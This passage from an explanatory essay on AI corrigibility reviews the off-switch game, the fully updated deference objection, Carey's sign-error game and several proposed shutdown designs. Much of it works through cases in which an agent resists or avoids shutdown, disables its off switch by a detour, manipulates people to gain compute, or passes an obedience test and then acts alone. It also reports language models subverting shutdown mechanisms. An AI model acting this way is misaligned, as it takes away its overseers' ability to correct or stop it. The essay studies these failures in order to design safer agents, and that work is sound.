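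Neth points out that the assistant might mishear the answer, and even a small chance of this can wipe out a gain of 0.5. If the assistant confuses yes and no with probability p, asking is worth 40.5 − 41p in the second case, so it should book without asking once p exceeds about 1.2%, compared with 31% in the first case. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about people who make mistakes. For example, a car driving a toddler to preschool understands the task much better than the toddler does, so it shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch.

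Neth adds that an agent that gives extra weight to the worst case can prefer to act without gathering free evidence, and so can an agent with imprecise probabilities. Designers might add either feature to make a robot more careful about unknown objectives, but this could weaken its reason to ask people.

Deference can fail even if the person never makes a mistake. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) shows that a robot with private information sometimes does best by avoiding shutdown, and that letting the robot and the person exchange a limited number of messages can make the robot defer less. The essay *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* extends the game to 100 rounds. A robot that hears "switch off" in the first round learns that its proposal was bad, but it may ignore the order so that it can propose something else in the next round. The essay solves this problem by letting the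 person answer "wait", so that "switch off" means no other proposal is worth hearing.

### Learning everything and then acting alone

In the off-switch game, the robot can learn about the person's objective only from her decision. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with other sources of information might disable its switch, learn what it needs to know, and then decide for itself. Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute developed this into a general objection, the problem of fully updated deference.

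The blog post *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) retells Yudkowsky's example with an agent that thinks people are equally likely to want blue paperclips, red paperclips or yellow staples. The agent starts making blue paperclips, and a programmer lunges for the off switch. The agent then rules out blue paperclips and gives the other two objectives 50% each. Suppose the right product scores 1, the wrong one scores 0, and people acting without the agent would score 0.6 whichever objective is right.

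| Option | Expected score |
|---|---|
| Guess between red paperclips and yellow staples | 0.5 |
| Make half of each | 0.5 |
| Accept shutdown and let people decide | 0.6 |
| Avoid shutdown, find out which is right, then make it | Almost 1 |

The last option makes the agent resist the programmer when it would otherwise accept shutdown. It resists while it is still uncertain because it expects to resolve the uncertainty later. Once it has learned all it can, it has no further reason to defer, and it may fill the world with red paperclips even though what people really wanted was never among its three objectives.

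Designers could try to make the agent believe that it can't learn which objective is right. Yudkowsky answers that deference requires a link between people's actions and the right objective, since otherwise the agent has no reason to expect people to serve that objective well. But the agent can learn from any such link by watching people. If no observation could settle the question, the agent gains nothing by waiting, so it averages over the remaining objectives and maximises the result, as it would a single known objective.

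Stuart Russell, who helped devise the off-switch game, objected in an exchange printed in *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* that this argument's example depends on a prior nobody should use, one that gives zero probability to everything except three kinds of office supplies. He also argued that a missing objective needn't be a disaster. If the agent's list includes a substitute that gives people 99.9% of what the true objective would, they would probably still do much better than on their own. Yudkowsky answered that every learning rule anyone knows how to state would settle far from human values. He added that the agent would stop investigating when more evidence was no longer worth gathering, which could happen long before it was certain.

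Ivan Vendrov defended objective uncertainty by setting the bad prior aside and assuming that the agent gives the true objective a positive probability. Suppose this agent refuses to shut down because it expects to serve people better by staying on. Shutting it down would be a mistake if the agent is right, and if it is wrong, it has made the kind of error that more capable agents should make less often. Vendrov concluded that the example mainly shows the danger of a bad prior, along with the burden of keeping an agent's beliefs accurate when developers are competing to build capable agents.

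Paul Christiano replied that many researchers want deference because they doubt anyone can write down a procedure that eventually learns the right objective. They hoped deference would get around that problem, but Yudkowsky's argument shows that uncertainty alone doesn't. Christiano allowed that uncertainty could still be useful while agents are far from having learned everything they can. Vendrov largely agreed, so the two differ mostly in emphasis.

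A catch-all doesn't satisfy Vendrov's condition, because it gives the missing objective no probability of its own. But it might still make the agent defer to people without ever learning the objective.

### A sign error that no order can correct

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) describes a game in which a programming error removes the true objective. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), the framework behind the off-switch game, a person and an AI agent share an objective that only the person knows. In Carey's game, the person knows a number θ, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The agent doesn't know θ, but the person can tell it which of two actions to take. The safe action is worth 1, and the risky one is worth 2 − 52θ, which is 2 if θ is 0 and −50 if θ is 1. In 10% of cases, a sign error makes the agent score the risky action as 2 + 52θ.

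An agent with this error always takes the risky action, because it expects that action to yield at least 2 whatever θ is. In 5% of cases the error is present and θ is 1, so the person loses 50. This lowers the expected value of the game by 2.5. The other cases add at most 1.45, so the expected value is negative whatever the person does.

Adding an off switch doesn't help. The agent treats an order to shut down as evidence about θ, but the risky action is better under both values of θ, so no order can change its choice.

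The outcome is better if the designers hard-code the agent to shut down on command. The person can then order the safe action and then order the agent to shut down. A working agent takes the safe action, worth 1. A faulty one heads for the risky outcome but shuts down on the way, which is worth 0. The expected value is 0.9.

This works only if the agent can't bypass the rule. If a faulty agent can reach the risky outcome without passing through the state in which the switch works, it does so, and the expected value is negative again. Carey considers rewarding the agent for shutting down, but a reward large enough to stop the faulty agent also stops the working one. Designers could instead compensate the agent for exactly what it would lose by shutting down, so that it won't take a detour that leaves it worse off. But it will still take a detour that brings even a tiny benefit, perhaps from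 reusing the switch's parts.

Checking the agent's predictions may not reveal the fault either. Carey imagines an agent that can't tell a good action from a bad one and always performs the bad one. Whenever the person chooses the good action, the agent records it as the choice it predicted. It would therefore pass Milli and colleagues' obedience test and then act on its own.

### How large the stakes must be under the catch-all

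Let c be an agent's residual credence. Let g be how much better it does on average by overriding the person if one of its explicit objectives is true, and let d be how much better it does by deferring if none of them is. The agent should defer if

c × d > (1 − c) × g

With c = 0.05 and g = 1, d has to be above 19. The threshold rises steeply as the reserve shrinks, as it does in the desk robot's choice between clearing and asking.

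When a rational person plays the off-switch game, g is never positive, so the robot does not need a catch-all. The catch-all matters when the explicit objectives favour overriding the person, as they do for an agent that has learned all it can about those objectives or thinks the person is making a mistake. The designers also need to measure g and d on a common scale, which is hard to do for an objective that nobody has described.

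In Carey's game, a faulty agent that believes θ is 1 expects the risky action to be worth 54, but the person would actually lose 50. With g at 54 and d at 50, the agent should defer only if c is above 52%. Setting c to 10% would match the true chance of an error, but that is too low to make the agent defer.

But the order to shut down is also evidence. Suppose the agent thinks the person would give this order with probability 0.005 if its reward function were correct and 0.5 if it were not. The order then raises c from 10% to about 92%, and the agent shuts down. A catch-all could therefore fix this failure, but only if the designers supplied both the order's likelihood under the catch-all and the value of d.

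### Whether the reserve survives further evidence

Even if the catch-all's probability, c, is large enough at first, it may soon become too small. Suppose c starts at 0.05 and the robot gives neatness the other 0.95. If each of the owner's actions has a probability of 0.9 under neatness and 0.6 under the catch-all, ten observations reduce the catch-all's odds by a factor of about 58. The threshold for d then rises from 19 to about 1,100.

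Part of the reserve can last longer because the evidence can't distinguish neatness from an objective that differs from it only in situations the robot hasn't met yet, just as it couldn't distinguish between Cohen and Hutter's twin models. If a fifth of the reserve belongs to such objectives and evidence eliminates the rest, the threshold levels off at about 95.

Designers could prevent c from falling below 0.05. But the robot would then no longer follow Bayes' rule, and based on its earlier beliefs, it would expect the floor to make some of its later decisions worse. It would therefore have a reason to remove the floor or avoid the evidence. Neth makes the related point that an agent with any doubt about whether it will update correctly can rationally refuse free information.

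### Whether people serve the missing objective better

The catch-all implies that the listed objectives are wrong, but it doesn't imply that the robot should obey its owner. Suppose the robot is carrying her papers away from a leaking pipe that she hasn't noticed, and she switches it off. Deferring is then worse than continuing under almost any missing objective that involves the papers, so d is negative.

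To make d positive, the designers have to add the premise that, if the list is wrong, the owner's instructions are a better guide than the robot's own estimate. This is reasonable if the missing objective is whatever she wants now, since her orders depend on it even if she can't describe it. It is less reasonable if the robot is trying to find what is right, or what she would want after long reflection.

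A robot that defers to its owner because its hypotheses may omit her true objective is assuming much more than "none of the above". It is assuming that she wants something it can't name and that her orders serve that objective. Unlike a stipulated utility for the unknown objective, this hypothesis makes predictions, such as that she will rarely regret an order. The robot can therefore test it, but frequent regret would be evidence against deferring to her.

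Poor methods can also make people look less reliable than they are. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) considers someone who has to choose between two options she can't compare and may choose differently each time. A robot that assumes she can rank every pair of options will interpret this as error and have less reason to defer to her. Benavoli and colleagues recommend letting people leave such pairs unranked. They also prove that a robot serving someone who makes mistakes will remain under her supervision only if it represents its uncertainty about her utilities.

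The owner's orders may be useful even if the robot's objective is correct. *The Veto Variable* (Clark, 2026) calls a goal settled only if the agent expects that human intervention won't correct the goal or the agent's errors in pursuing it. A robot that is certain its owner wants a clear desk could still defer to her because she may have seen that it is about to knock over a lamp. A catch-all hypothesis over objectives doesn't account for this reason to defer.

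### Whether the robot could learn the objective by watching

Yudkowsky's objection assumes that if people's actions follow the right objective, the agent can work out what that objective is. This assumption fails when the agent can't express the objective. When the owner restores the order of her papers, her actions serve her objective well, but a robot that only counts loose sheets can't learn it from them. If the catch-all hypothesis is true, the robot would gain nothing by avoiding shutdown to learn. A catch-all for inexpressible objectives can therefore support deference in a way that uncertainty among listed objectives can't.

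However, the robot might learn what the owner will allow without learning why. If she puts back every sheet it moves, it can predict that she will object to the next move, and it can then leave the sheets alone. Once it predicts her orders well enough, it no longer needs to wait for them.

The robot may also expect to gain new features, from an engineer or from a language model that suggests them. Suppose that by staying on, it would learn the missing objective with probability ℓ, and could then do better by g than if it had deferred. It should now defer only if

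c × [(1 − ℓ)d − ℓg] > (1 − c) × g

With c = 0.05 and g = 1, the threshold for d is 19 if ℓ is 0%, 39 if ℓ is 50%, and 199 if ℓ is 90%. More capable agents can usually express more and learn faster, so this reason to defer is likely to weaken as they improve.

### Deference that doesn't depend on the learned objective

Carey concludes that a shutdown command should work even if the prior or reward function contains errors. Designers should aim for a small shutdown module that is simple enough to verify and can override everything else. The agent must also have no incentive to remove, damage or ignore the module. This requirement is harder to meet, as the detours in Carey's game show.

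Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, give three conditions under which people don't lose on average:

- The agent shuts down whenever someone tells it to.
- The person gives that order whenever, on the information she has, she should expect stopping to be better than continuing.
- Stopping the agent has an expected utility of at least zero, so it can't protect itself by becoming indispensable.

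In the proof, the agent continues only when continuing is expected to be at least as good as stopping, and stopping is worth at least zero. This doesn't depend on the agent's list of objectives, but it does require a person who recognises when the agent should stop. The conditions also allow other kinds of influence. Carey and Everitt give the example of an agent that cures cancer while manipulating someone into giving it more computing power. Clark similarly argues that an agent with a settled goal, even human welfare, has a reason to make overrides less likely, because it can do so without harming anyone.

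Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, builds deference into what the agent maximises but keeps it separate from the task. The agent adds up five scores, listed here from the largest weight to the smallest:

1. Deference, which is +1 for waiting for approval and −1 for acting without it or switching itself off.
2. Keeping the off switch usable.
3. Telling the truth.
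4. Avoiding irreversible changes.
5. Doing the task well.

Call the weights α₁ to α₅, and let the task score lie between −B and B. One of Nayebi's conditions is

α₁ > α₃ + ½α₄ + Bα₅

Nayebi proves that in a single round an agent with suitable weights always waits for approval. Nothing in the task score can outweigh deference, so the decision no longer depends on the agent's residual credence or the value of the missing objective. For example, if B is 10 and the last three weights are 50, 45 and 1, the weight on deference must be above 82.5.

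The guarantee is weaker if the agent has to learn the scores. Nayebi's upper limit on the probability of a violation then grows in proportion to the planning errors and to the largest error in the learned total score in any situation. If the deference score had the wrong sign, the limit would be useless and the agent would avoid asking for approval. The design reduces what the programmers must get right, but Carey's problem can still occur in what remains.

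Nayebi's theorem for many rounds also has a very restrictive condition. It requires a safety margin that can't exceed α₄ to be larger than

2γ/(1 − γ) × (α₁ + α₂ + α₃ + α₄ + Bα₅)

where γ is the discount factor, the value of a reward one round later relative to the same reward now. Since α₄ is the smallest of the first four weights, their sum is more than four times α₄, and the condition can hold only if γ is below 1/9. An agent that discounts the future this steeply would be of little use for tasks that take many steps.

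Always waiting for approval also causes problems. *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* describes a household robot that checks with its owner before picking up each mug and rinsing each plate. It would probably never do anything she objected to, but it would need so much of her attention that it would be practically useless.

Benavoli and colleagues give the shutdown instruction lexical priority, so the agent compares options by obedience first and considers the task only to break ties. This removes the need for a limit on the task score. The agent must prefer shutting down if the person has asked for it and staying on if she hasn't, which Benavoli and colleagues consider hard to learn from preference data. Writing the rule into an instruction isn't enough. In an experiment they cite, several language models sometimes subverted a shutdown mechanism to finish their tasks. Most of the models resisted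 more often when the instruction to allow shutdown was in the system prompt, which is supposed to take precedence over users' requests.

*Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) changes the agent's goal so that it loses no reward by accepting shutdown. Suppose an agent scores 10 for going straight to a target and refusing any order to shut down, 9 for first making a detour to disable the shutdown switch, and 6 for going straight and accepting orders. Hudson lets the agent refuse orders without penalty, which makes the detour pointless. The agent's new reward, given as soon as it chooses an action, is the score that action would have earned if the agent refused orders, plus a small bonus for accepting them. Going straight and accepting orders now scores 10 plus the bonus, so it is the best choice.

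This method works for almost any goal, including a mistaken one, and doesn't require the agent to doubt its objective. But Hudson notes that interfering with the channel for orders must leave the agent at least slightly worse off. If dismantling the switch gave it useful parts, the agent could still prefer to dismantle it, as in Carey's game.

A shutdown rule alone also can't protect the desk while the owner is out, because the robot could clear her papers before she had a chance to stop it. A catch-all hypothesis could make the robot ask her first. If the probability reserved for the catch-all were too small for that, she could still switch the robot off when she came home, though the papers might already be out of order.
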